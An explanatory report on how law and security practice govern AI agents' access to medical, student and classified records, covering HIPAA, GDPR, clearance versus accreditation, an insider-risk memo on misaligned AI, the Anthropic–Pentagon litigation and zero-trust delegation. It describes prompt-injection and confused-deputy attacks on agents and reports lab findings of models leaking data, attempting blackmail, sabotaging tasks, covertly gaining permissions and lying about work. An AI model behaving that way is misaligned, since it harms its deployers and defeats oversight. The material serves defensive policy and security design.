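A lawful role doesn't by itself give its holder access to a patient's whole chart. HIPAA's minimum necessary rule requires "reasonable efforts" to limit the patient information used, disclosed or requested to what the purpose requires. The rule, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, places this duty on covered entities and business associates. They can use an agent's instructions and permissions to carry it out.

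For internal uses, the rule bases access on job roles. According to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a hospital must identify which people or classes of people in its workforce need access, what kinds of information they need, and under what conditions. This scheme has no category for software. The obvious solution is to give an agent no more access than the staff who would otherwise do the task, so an agent preparing insurance forms would get a billing clerk's access rather than a surgeon's.

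HHS allows a hospital to use or disclose an entire medical record without case-by-case justification if its written policies identify the whole record as the amount reasonably necessary for a stated purpose. The policy has to show that the purpose requires the whole record. Uncertainty about which pages an agent will need is a weak reason to write such a policy for every agent, because it concerns how the agent searches rather than what the purpose requires. Still, the rule requires only reasonable efforts, and a clerk looking for one test result also scrolls past a good deal of other material.

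The most important exception to the minimum necessary rule is for treatment. The rule does not apply when someone discloses information to a health care provider for treatment, or when a provider requests it for that purpose. If a specialist asks a hospital for a patient's history, the hospital does not have to work out which pages the specialist needs. This is because a doctor may not know what matters until they have read it, and leaving something out can injure the patient.

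The exception covers disclosures to providers and requests by them, but not a hospital's internal uses, where HHS expects access to follow staff roles. The rule therefore still applies to a clinical agent that summarizes a chart for the patient's own doctor in the same hospital, although the doctor's need is broad enough that the limit may make little practical difference.

### An insurance approval for a back scan

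Suppose a patient has had lower back pain for two months. A hospital doctor orders an MRI scan, which the patient's insurer will pay for only if it approves the scan in advance. The hospital gives the paperwork to an AI agent hosted by a vendor. The insurer wants to know the diagnosis, the symptoms, what treatment the patient has tried over the past six weeks, and whether there are earlier scans.

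The scan is treatment, but HIPAA classes the request for approval as payment. The insurer is not a health care provider either, so the treatment exception does not apply and the agent may use only what the request requires. HIPAA has no list of documents for this, but a sensible hospital would let the agent read:

- the order for the scan and the diagnosis behind it
- notes from visits about the back pain, including symptoms such as weakness in a leg
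- the dates and results of physical therapy and pain medication
- reports of earlier spine scans
- the patient's insurance details.

It would keep the agent out of notes on unrelated care, such as fertility treatment, and out of other patients' charts, including those of relatives on the same insurance plan. It would also block access to psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps separately from the chart, because HIPAA generally requires the patient's written authorization before anyone else uses them.

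It can be hard to tell which parts of a chart are relevant to back pain. A history of cancer raises the possibility of a tumour in the spine and may justify a scan without six weeks of other treatment. A history of injecting drugs can also matter because it raises the risk of a spinal infection. An agent restricted to notes about the back would miss both, and the insurer might refuse a scan that the patient urgently needs. The hospital could let the agent check the chart's list of diagnoses for a few specific conditions without opening the related notes. A doctor could also add the relevant history to the order.

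The agent must then decide what to send. HIPAA's list of transactions between providers and insurers includes authorization requests, and HHS exempts the data elements that the official transaction standards require from the minimum necessary rule. Filling in a required diagnosis field therefore raises no minimum necessary question, but attaching three years of clinic notes does. The attachment might speed up approval, since the insurer's reviewer would not have to ask for more, but the hospital would have disclosed far more than the request needed. The insurer, as a covered entity, must also limit what it asks for.

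If the insurer approves the scan and the agent then sends the patient's history to an outside radiologist, the treatment exception applies and the hospital may send the full record. The same agent may therefore send the radiologist pages that it had to withhold from the insurer.

Several companies receive patient information along the way:

| Company | What it receives | Role under HIPAA | Who contracts with it |
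|---|---|---|---|
| Agent company | Every record the agent opens, and its notes and drafts | Business associate | The hospital |
| Cloud host | Stored copies, perhaps encrypted | Subcontractor and business associate | The agent company |
| Model provider | The text that the agent reads and writes | Subcontractor and business associate | The agent company |
| Insurer | The finished request and its attachments | Covered entity | No business associate agreement needed |
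| Review firm hired by the insurer | The request, as far as it needs it | The insurer's business associate | The insurer |

The model provider may see more of the chart than the insurer does. If the agent opens twelve notes and uses three, the insurer receives information from three, but the model provider has processed all twelve. Limiting what the agent sends to the insurer doesn't change this, so the hospital also has to limit which notes the agent opens. If the hospital hosted both the agent and the model, the first three companies would drop out of the table, leaving only the insurer and its review firm.

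### What HHS has said about AI, and where its rules stand

HHS's definitions, contract terms and access-control standard don't mention AI agents. Its closest detailed guidance is on cloud computing, which covers who holds the role when an outside company's computers process the records. HHS doesn't certify products as compliant, so a vendor's claim that its agent is "HIPAA-compliant" is not an official finding.

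HHS addressed AI more directly in January 2025, when it proposed a large revision of the Security Rule and discussed AI tools in its explanation. It said that a hospital's risk analysis should consider how much patient information a tool accesses, who receives the data and who receives the output. These are good questions to ask about an agent, but HHS treats the tool as something the hospital has to manage, and the proposal would not change the legal roles.

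That revision is not close to taking effect. HHS had planned to finish it in May 2026 but moved it to its list of long-term actions, with a target of July 2027, according to the EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026). The association represents companies that make electronic record systems and has objections to the proposal. It calculated that compliance would take one developer more than 12,700 hours. HHS received more than 4,700 public comments, many about cost. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) still described the changes as proposals on November 4, 2026. One of them would require multi-factor authentication, usually a password plus something like a code sent to a phone, for nearly all technology. HHS would have to clarify how that applies to a program with no phone. For now, the 2003 wording on software programs remains in force.

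A second proposal addressed agents more directly. Federal "information blocking" rules restrict providers and health technology companies from obstructing lawful access to electronic health information. In December 2025, HHS's health technology office proposed to state explicitly that access and use include automated means, such as autonomous AI systems. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the office finalized other parts of the package in October 2026 and postponed the information-blocking proposals. If HHS adopts the change later, it would affect when a hospital may turn away software sent by someone entitled to the records, but it wouldn't make the software a business associate.

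HHS did finish a separate set of changes to the Privacy Rule, published on November 19, 2026 and effective January 19, 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). Hospitals then have 180 days to comply, with extra time to amend some business associate agreements (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The changes define a "personal health application" as an app that a patient directs and that no covered entity or business associate manages. Patients will also get their records within 15 days of asking instead of 30, with one extension possible.

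A patient's own AI agent could be such an app. It would need neither of HIPAA's two roles, because it would receive the records through the patient's right to them. HIPAA would usually not cover the records once the company behind the agent held them. The patient would have more say over the agent than in the back-scan example, but less legal protection if the company misused the records.

### The European comparison

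The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reaches a similar result in different terms. A hospital that decides why and how to use patient data is a "controller", and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a "processor". Like HIPAA, Article 28 requires a contract between them, but it gives the hospital more control over subcontractors, because a processor may not bring in another processor without the controller's written authorization. If that authorization is general, the processor must announce changes and give the controller a chance to object. A hospital in the EU should therefore learn which company supplies the model, while an American one may have to ask. Article 29 forbids anyone who has access to the data under the authority of the controller or processor, such as a nurse or a vendor's engineer, to process it except on the controller's instructions. An agent fits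 neither category, because the GDPR defines a processor as a natural or legal person or a public or other body, and Article 29 covers people. The agent's processing counts as that of the hospital or company that runs it. Article 28 also says, more directly than HIPAA does, that a processor counts as a controller for any processing whose purposes and means it decides for itself in breach of the regulation. If a vendor lets its agent use patient records for a purpose the hospital never set, the vendor may have to answer for that use as a controller, and it can't defend itself by pointing out that the agent chose the step.

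## The view that agents should be vetted like cleared staff

Under FERPA and HIPAA, organisations can hold the roles that give access to records, so a university or hospital can often explain who read a file by naming a company. Under the American rules for classified information, officials investigate each person individually before showing them anything secret, and keep checking on them afterwards. Some AI safety researchers want the government to adapt that process for AI agents, which already work on military networks.

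### Clearance for people, accreditation for machines

Section 4.1 of Executive Order 13526 requires a person to have a clearance, a need to know and a signed nondisclosure agreement to access classified information. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, provides the text.

The order in vLex's *Access to Classified Information* requires a background investigation for an employee to get a clearance. According to older government guidance reposted on the website The Black Vault, signers learn their duties and the consequences of failing in them from the nondisclosure agreement, which also gives the government a basis for civil or administrative action.

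The order has separate rules for computers, under which agencies must make sure that "automated information systems" keep unauthorized people out and keep the information intact. The definition covers any assembly of hardware, software or firmware set up to process, store or communicate data, so it easily includes an agent. An official accredits each system, accepting the risk of running it with information of a given sensitivity. The system needs no eligibility finding and signs nothing. The Pentagon requires accreditation for all its AI systems, according to its guide to their cybersecurity (DoD, 2025). The official considers test results, the system's mission and the actions it performs. The system's owner must track any serious weakness until someone fixes it.

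The distinction matters for agents because the order defines access as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information" and grants it only to persons. If reading a cable counted as gaining knowledge, an agent could never lawfully read one. The order avoids this problem by treating computers as storage for classified information rather than as recipients of it.

In a notice of March 30, 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) continued to treat AI as a machine rather than as cleared staff. The notice forbids agency staff to enter classified information into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for such information (ISOO, 2026). The ban also covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material that the government protects without classifying it.

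Whether a system falls under the ban depends on what it is connected to. An analyst breaks the rule by pasting a secret cable into a public chatbot, but not by giving it to an agent on an accredited network, even if testers have caught that agent opening files outside its task. Agencies must still meet every other safeguarding requirement, but ISOO sets no test of how an AI system behaves. It advises agencies to consult their information officers, cybersecurity officers and classification staff, but doesn't mention the personnel-security officials who handle clearances.

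The notice also sorts AI systems into types, and agents fit them awkwardly. ISOO describes a "closed" system as one whose logic stays fixed after deployment and which gives consistent output for identical inputs. An "open" system takes in new material and adapts to it, and an asymmetric one takes in outside information but does not pass on what users tell it. An agent on a classified network may run on a fixed model, as a closed system does, yet choose different steps when given the same request twice, and it reads new files as it works. These types help an agency work out where information might flow, but are less useful for deciding what an agent may do with the files and tools it has.

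### The argument that agents are an insider risk

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that this leaves a gap. Their June memo comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive and harmful behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. They define insider risk by two elements, authorized access and actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not. They argue that AI models in government now have such access and are capable of such actions.

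Most insider-risk policies, however, define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel". An agency's insider-risk programme may therefore cover a cleared analyst but not the agent working on the same files. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that this gap could make AI models a greater risk than people, since agencies already have ways to detect and stop human insiders.

The memo supports the point about access with a list of deployments, drawn mostly from government announcements and press reports. AI models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7 on its scale of data sensitivity. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has reached more than 1.3 million users. The Marine Corps has adopted it as its standard AI platform, and the Navy uses it for controlled unclassified information. Staff can build agents on GenAI.mil and run them on the Pentagon's most sensitive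 unclassified data, at Impact Level 5. Two of the press reports in the memo's references put the number of these agents at 100,000. Other reports describe the National Security Agency using limited-release models to look for exploitable vulnerabilities, and AI systems helping to identify and rank targets in live operations.

GenAI.mil, the most widely used of these systems, handled only unclassified work as of April 2026, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), although a Pentagon official said the department wanted AI tools at every classification level. The 100,000 agents are therefore evidence that staff can create agents quickly and in large numbers, but not that those agents are reading classified material.

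As evidence that agents may act harmfully, Pistillo and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which models leaked information, attempted blackmail or sabotaged their tasks. They acknowledge that such results don't establish how models will behave once deployed. But their argument doesn't depend on the experiments, because insider risk includes accidental disclosures, which the government calls "spills". If agents have access and sometimes make mistakes, there is reason to consider them an insider risk.

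The memo goes too far in calling this risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. A leaked cable may do the same damage whether an analyst or an agent leaked it, but the causes and remedies differ. Counselling might help an employee with a grievance, but it would not stop an agent from following instructions hidden in a document.

In their memo, Pistillo and colleagues call for the government to adapt the measures it uses for people. Agencies would test each model adversarially in its intended setting and on its intended task. Once it was deployed, they would monitor it continuously and block harmful actions as well as report them. They would also add controls designed to prevent harm even if a model got past the tests and monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues also call for rules on which behaviours and anomalies would disqualify a model from access, and for procedures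 to contain it, revoke its authority and hold a formal review.

Much of this resembles what the machine route already requires. DoD assesses and authorizes its AI systems, and it recommends reviewing their outputs at least whenever a system comes up for re-authorization. But the DoD guide covers cybersecurity and leaves performance standards for AI systems to other documents, while Pistillo and colleagues want to know what a model tends to do with access it legitimately has. A system that is well defended against intruders could still send a file to the wrong person.

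The rules on disqualification are the least developed part of the proposal. Likely grounds include gaining permissions covertly and lying about completed work, both of which the memo lists among behaviours seen in experiments. A threshold is hard to set. A security officer who catches an analyst in a forbidden file can ask for an explanation and consider the analyst's record. But if one agent in 100,000 opens a forbidden file, the officer has to decide whether that disqualifies the agent, the task it was performing or the model behind all 100,000.

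### Why insider risk does not imply insider status

Insider risk is a reason to watch and restrict an agent, but making the agent an authorized insider would give it a basis for receiving information. Under Executive Order 13526, one agency may generally pass classified information to another when the recipient meets the conditions for access. If an agent could meet those conditions, staff might come to treat it as a cleared colleague. The computer it ran on would still need accreditation, but the agent would have gained a status that the insider-risk argument doesn't justify.

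Pistillo and colleagues describe agents as having access "comparable to cleared personnel" and want equally rigorous precautions, but they do not ask for agents to be treated as authorized insiders under access rules. Agencies could take these precautions by adding software to the definition of an insider in their monitoring programmes, without changing the conditions for a person's access.

### Which parts of vetting have a counterpart

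Background checks on staff have a partial counterpart in the checks the Pentagon made on Claude, an AI model, and its maker, Anthropic, before the Pentagon and the company fell out. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. Other officials authorized Claude for cloud systems holding sensitive unclassified data. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also tested each new model before approving it for operations, using prompts that imitated real work and comparing the model's behaviour with baselines and human responses. The government investigated the company, the system and the model, but it did not clear an agent.

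Testing has an advantage over a background investigation because testers can put a model through thousands of situations, while an investigator can mostly only ask what a person has done before. But test results go out of date sooner. Anthropic replaces a Claude model by training a new one, so the old model's clean record is weak evidence about its successor. A test also predicts conduct only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

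Loyalty, as clearance officials assess it, has no working counterpart in AI agents. Those officials consider foreign relatives, unpaid debts and allegiance to the United States, among other things, and an agent has none of these. The nearest equivalent is alignment, which means that a model's goals match what its developer and deployer intended. Pistillo and colleagues call misalignment an open scientific problem, so an agency can't simply certify that a model is aligned. Prompt injection can also make an agent act against its deployer without anything like disloyalty.

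A nondisclosure agreement informs signers of their duties and exposes them to legal action. An agency can serve roughly the first purpose by instructing an agent to keep a file secret. But legal action can fall only on the vendor, through a contract, or on the officials who deploy the agent, who have already signed their own agreements. On this point the vetting view agrees with the tool view that legal responsibility rests with people and companies.

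Continuous vetting is the part of the clearance process that applies best to AI agents. The government now checks on cleared staff throughout their careers, and it can watch an agent much more closely. A well-designed system can record every file an agent opens and every tool it uses, and can suspend the agent in the middle of a task. This monitoring doesn't intrude on anyone's private life, although the logs may contain sensitive material. The ability to monitor agents this closely doesn't establish how much misconduct would be caught or whether any would be deterred.

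The analogy fails at scale because a clearance decision covers one person, while the approval of a model can cover every agent that runs on it. If investigators wrongly clear one person in a thousand, 100,000 cleared people would include about 100 who should have been refused, and they would probably go wrong in different ways and at different times. If 100,000 agents run on one model with a serious flaw, all of them may have it. An outsider who finds a hidden instruction that works on one agent can try it on the rest.

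Shared flaws also weaken some familiar safeguards. A second agent built on the same model may miss the same things as the first, which a second analyst might notice. Withdrawing access is also harder, because disqualifying a model could stop every agent that depends on it, while an agency can suspend one analyst and keep working. The Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products when it ordered their removal in March 2026.

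Agents that share a model do not all pose the same danger. One may only be able to read maintenance schedules, while another can search intelligence reports and send messages. An agency therefore has to examine the tools, memory and permissions it gives each agent, as well as the model. The advantage of a shared model over a human staff is that a successful repair can reach every agent at once.

### The compartment problem

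Intelligence agencies divide secrets into compartments so that one leak exposes only part of what they know. Executive Order 13526 permits special access programs for exceptionally vulnerable information and requires the number of people in each to be reasonably small. A single AI model that works across compartments can defeat this arrangement.

Training can leak information between compartments. When a developer trains a model on a set of files, the process adjusts the numerical weights that determine the model's output. Information from all the files may affect the same weights, so an administrator cannot lock away one file's contents as they could lock a folder. A user who asks the right questions might then extract secrets from a file they have no permission to open. Memory can cause a similar leak without training. If an agent keeps notes from work on one compartment and consults them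 while helping someone cleared only for another, it has carried information between the two.

Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that an analyst who covers Iraq has no business reading reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. But if an assistant had absorbed all the agency's files, that analyst could ask it for the real names of the agency's sources in some part of Asia. Raymond now runs a company that prepares documents for AI systems, including the government's, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, who works at a think tank, describes the same dilemma. "Feed it enough, it knows too much," she told German, but a model that receives too little can't do its job.

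The order's definition of access makes this a legal problem before anything leaks. Since access includes the "opportunity" to gain knowledge, an analyst arguably has access to a compartment as soon as they can question a model that might reveal its contents. The safe course is to limit such a model to people cleared for everything in its training data. If 300 people are cleared for one compartment and 200 for another, but only 20 for both, then only those 20 could use a model trained on both. Each additional compartment would tend to reduce the number further.

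The usual remedy is to keep secrets out of the model's training data and let it look them up. Software stores the documents in separate libraries and gives each analyst access only to those that match their clearance and work. When an analyst asks a question, the software searches those libraries and gives the model the relevant passages to write an answer. Many secure systems then erase the session. If the Iraq analyst asks about sources in China, the search finds nothing, and the model has no secret training data to draw on.

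This solves much of the problem, provided the software applies the analyst's permissions and not a broader set belonging to the agent. An agent that serves a whole team is harder to handle, because an answer written for a member with wide access may go into a document that everybody reads. Separate libraries also remove some of the benefit of AI, since an agency might want an agent that can connect a shipment in one compartment with a payment in another.

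Human analysts cleared for two compartments know material from both, and the government relies on their judgment, their signed promises and the threat of punishment to stop them from sharing it with the wrong colleague. With separate libraries, it doesn't have to rely on an agent's discretion in the same way, because the agent never receives the material it would have to withhold. System design is therefore the best available answer to the compartment problem, with vetting of the model as a second line of defence.

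Official guidance is thin. DoD notes only that AI systems on missions involving sensitive compartmented information, a category of closely held intelligence, must follow existing Pentagon and intelligence-community policies. The question is becoming more pressing. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that a model has already been fine-tuned (trained further for a particular use) on Pentagon data. German mentions another report that the Pentagon was discussing training models on secret data, which drew immediate criticism.

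### The vendor's influence over later versions

Giving a person a security clearance also assumes that no outside company can remake them between checks, but an AI vendor can do something close to that by training the next version of its model. In a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, courts considered whether this influence is a security risk.

The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed it to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

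The Pentagon's original case included the fear that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The government then focused on updates, arguing that Anthropic might supply a new version that it had "poisoned".

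On August 27 the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the statute concerned covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement over a contract. It reasoned that many defence technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the Pentagon had not explained in the record why its own tests of new models would miss them. The court also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

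The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other statute on September 25, by two votes to one. Anthropic had told the judges that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On this view, a vendor can pose a risk through future versions even if it cannot control the current one.

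The majority also held that the risk does not depend on bad motives. The statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system to deny its operation, and the majority read that word neutrally, as meaning roughly to arrange or control something skilfully. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant subversive and deceptive acts. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, sides with the dissent in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that the ruling could turn ordinary licence terms into security risks. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche gave the government's position in a statement quoted by MeriTalk, saying that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company".

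At the hearing in May, two of the judges raised a concern that went beyond the vendor's intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the kill switch and pointed to the model's unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Axios notes that AI models in general are opaque, so the concern would also apply to a replacement for Claude.

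The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. They rest on different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower one. Neither ruling depends on the vendor being able to access a deployed model, and both courts recognised that the vendor produces the next version. For an agency that wants to vet its agents, much therefore depends on whether tests can expose behaviour that a vendor has deliberately hidden in a new version. If they can, the agency can manage the vendor's influence by testing each version before using it. Otherwise, it has to trust the vendor, and Anthropic's facility clearance did not settle for the Pentagon whether the company could be trusted.

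On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Until the court acts, the September ruling leaves the designation under the broader statute in force.

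## The view that an agent needs its own identity and little trust

Many security specialists would rather build systems that depend less on vetting whether an agent deserves trust. In such systems, a badly behaved agent, or a good one that an outsider has hijacked, can do little damage even if nobody can tell the two apart.

ASD's ACSC set out this view in detail in guidance published in spring 2026, written with two cyber agencies from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The guidance covers how systems should treat an agent but does not settle who holds the legal role.

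### An identity, a registry and a check at every step

ASD's ACSC and its partners want developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal", meaning a party that other systems can recognise separately, with its own cryptographic keys. The agent signs a message with its private key, and the records system verifies the signature with the matching public key. Unlike a password, the private key never has to leave its owner. The key protects much less if several agents share it or an organisation leaves it unchanged for years, and the agencies warn that attackers steal such keys.

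The organisation then keeps a registry of its agents and the roles each may fill. Its systems reject any agent or key missing from the registry, and staff periodically compare the registry with the agents that are running. This check could find an agent left over from last year's pilot that still has a working login.

A listed agent still has to pass a check for each request. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation's agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information, and the organisation adds an outside scheduling component without reviewing its permissions properly. The system authorises everything once, at start-up, so an attacker who compromises the component can use sensitive account-management functions without another check, and can then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request wouldn't remove the attacker, but it could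 block a function that the ticket didn't call for. Under this approach, which security specialists call zero trust, a request is checked even if it comes from inside the network or follows one that passed.

A valid key identifies the agent making a request, but that agent may be following someone else's instructions. The agencies also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. Prompt injection can get past attestation because it changes the text the agent reads, not its code. Permissions therefore have to be narrow enough that a hijacked agent with valid credentials can't do much damage.

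### The confused deputy

A trusted program is a confused deputy when a less privileged party gets it to use its greater permissions on that party's behalf. The computer scientist Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler could write to a protected directory that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user who had no access to the billing file told the compiler to save its output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

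ASD's ACSC and its partners give a modern version, in which an agent handles procurement:

1. To save effort, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files. It reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and accept what it does without checking.
3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses in its work.
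4. The attacker uses this foothold to send the agent carefully worded requests to change contracts or approve payments.
5. The agent carries them out with its own permissions. The financial system sees a request from an agent that may approve payments, so it complies and raises no alert.
6. The audit log shows a trusted agent doing its usual job, which delays discovery.

The failure comes at the fifth step, where the financial system checks whether the agent may approve a payment, but nothing checks whether the party behind the request is authorized to approve it.

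An attacker can misuse an agent without breaking in. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent can write to any part of the file system, so it installs the patch and deletes the logs, which the employee could not have deleted directly.

The procurement agent had its own identity, so a separate identity isn't enough. A borrowed login even has one advantage, because an agent working in a front-desk clerk's account can open only what the clerk can open, so the clerk gains no extra access by manipulating it.

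But a borrowed login makes attacks by outsiders worse. Suppose a student's email contains hidden instructions and an agent in an adviser's account obeys them. The agent can reach the files of all the adviser's students, and the university can't apply a stricter rule to agents, because nothing in its systems shows that an agent is using the account. When the university discovers the problem, it may have to lock the adviser out to stop the agent.

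### How a token delegates authority

Delegation avoids both problems by giving the agent part of the user's authority under stated limits, while keeping the two parties distinct. Systems usually do this with a token, a small signed record that the agent presents with its requests. NIST is considering OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing tokens, for this purpose. OAuth is already the main way to authorise agents under the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data.

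In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published an extension to OAuth that lets one token name two parties. In the registration-hold example, it could work as follows. The adviser signs in and asks the agent about the hold. The agent proves its own identity to the university's authorization server and presents evidence of the adviser's sign-in. If the server's policy allows the combination, it issues a token with these contents:

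| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Subject | The adviser, whose authority the agent is using |
| Actor | The agent that is making the request |
| Audience | The billing system, so other systems should reject the token |
| Scope | Read one student's account |
| Expiry | Fifteen minutes after issue |

The billing system verifies the token's signature, confirms that the token is meant for that system and hasn't expired, and then checks whether the token's scope covers the requested action. Its log can record that the agent opened the account for the adviser. Many existing systems have coarser scopes, such as "read billing", so the university would have to add the restriction to one student.

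The same extension permits impersonation, in which the token names only the user. The receiving system then can't distinguish the agent from the adviser, much as with a borrowed login. So even if a vendor says its product "supports OAuth", the agent may not appear in the logs under its own name.

Agents that start sub-agents need a longer record. The token can list earlier actors, so an auditor can trace a sub-agent's request back to the agent that started it, and then to the adviser. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to record these chains and set an explicit expiry for each delegation. They would also forbid agents from changing their own privileges.

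A short life limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. But a system that checks only the signature and the expiry will accept the token until it expires, even if the university has already disabled the agent. This is one reason for the agencies to want a central check on each request as well.

### The overlap rule

Once a system knows both parties, it can apply a simple rule: an agent may do something only if the user may do it, the agent's own ceiling allows it, and the current task calls for it. If U is the set of actions open to the user, A the set within the agent's ceiling and T the set granted for the task, the agent's effective rights are

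E = U ∩ A ∩ T

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend the parts of this formula, though they don't state the formula itself. They criticise a calendar bot that fails to apply U because it can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking. Their registry ties each agent to authorised roles, which gives A, and they would limit privileges to the minimum each task requires, which gives T.

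Suppose an adviser has 200 students and may read each one's registration, billing and aid files. The university's hold-checking agent may read registration and billing files for all 30,000 students, but no aid files. For this request, the university grants access to all three of one student's files for fifteen minutes.

| Source of the limit | Files it allows |
|---|---|
| Adviser's rights (U) | 200 students × 3 files = 600 |
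| Agent's ceiling (A) | 30,000 students × 2 files = 60,000 |
| Task grant (T) | 1 student × 3 files = 3 |
| Overlap (E) | 1 student × 2 files = 2 |

The agent can find the hold and see that an aid payment never arrived, but it can't open the aid file to learn why. It has to report back to the adviser, who opens the file if the reason matters. This takes the adviser an extra minute or so, but it keeps family-income details from the agent and any company that hosts it.

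Each of the three limits prevents a different kind of improper access. Without the task grant, a hijacked agent could read all 400 files belonging to the adviser's students, not just this student's. Without the ceiling, it could read the aid file. The user's rights matter most when the user has fewer rights than the agent. If the agent weren't limited by those rights, a front-desk clerk who may see registration files but not billing files could ask it about a hold and get the billing details, which would make the agent a confused deputy.

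The rule doesn't cover what happens to a file after the agent opens it. If the agent can also send email, hidden text in the billing file might cause it to send both permitted files to a stranger. The university therefore has to limit sending as strictly as reading, for instance by letting the agent email only the adviser.

It also assumes that there is a user. An agent that checks every student for holds each night does not act for any particular user. The registrar could authorise the job and supply U, but T would then cover 30,000 students and restrict very little. Most of the protection would have to come from a low ceiling, perhaps one that let the agent see only whether a hold exists.

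Somebody also has to write the task grant. Advisers won't list the permitted files each time they ask a question, and a grant that covers whatever might be useful does little to limit the agent. Researchers have built systems that try to derive the permissions from the request.

### What NIST has asked

NIST put many of these problems to industry in a concept paper published on February 5, 2026, with comments due by April 2. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. Its questions include:

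- what information an agent's identity should contain, and whether the identity should last or exist only for a task
- what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys
- how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need
- how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action and convey what it intends to do
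- how to handle delegation when an agent acts on a user's behalf, and how to tie its identity to the human who approves an action
- how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources.

It is hard to decide when a changed agent needs a new identity. If a vendor replaces the model behind an agent but keeps its name and keys, the registry will show the same agent even though it may behave differently. Creating a new identity for each new model or tool would make the registry more informative, but staff would have to approve far more entries.

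The last question exposes a gap in the overlap rule. A user may be allowed to see each of ten records even though together they reveal something more sensitive than any one of them. Checking the records one at a time won't catch this. NIST asks whether authorization policies could change as an agent gains new tools and resources. Such changes would help here only if the system could recognise a sensitive combination.

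NIST is considering several standards besides OAuth. OpenID Connect carries information about who has signed in, and SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running software. SCIM automates the creation and removal of accounts, so it could help an organisation revoke an agent's identity across many systems at once. Next Generation Access Control can change permissions in response to events and supports delegation directly. Most of the technical parts therefore exist already, but it is harder to combine them and decide what the policies should be.

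The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November 10 conference session. Galluzzo, one of the paper's four authors, was to explain there what NIST had learned from the responses. The description still calls the demonstration project "planned". The project is supposed to produce a practice guide with example systems that NIST builds in its laboratories from commercially available technology. Universities and hospitals that are deploying agents now have to do so without the guide.

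In the first phase, NIST also intends to concentrate on agents inside organisations, where the deployer has more control, and to postpone work on a difficult group, external agents from untrusted sources. An adviser's commercial browser agent belongs to that postponed group.

### Lending access when the owner objects

A delegation token requires cooperation from whoever runs the records system. A user can avoid this by letting an agent work in an account that is already open, but the system's owner may object. Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company, tests whether the owner can stop this under computer-crime law.

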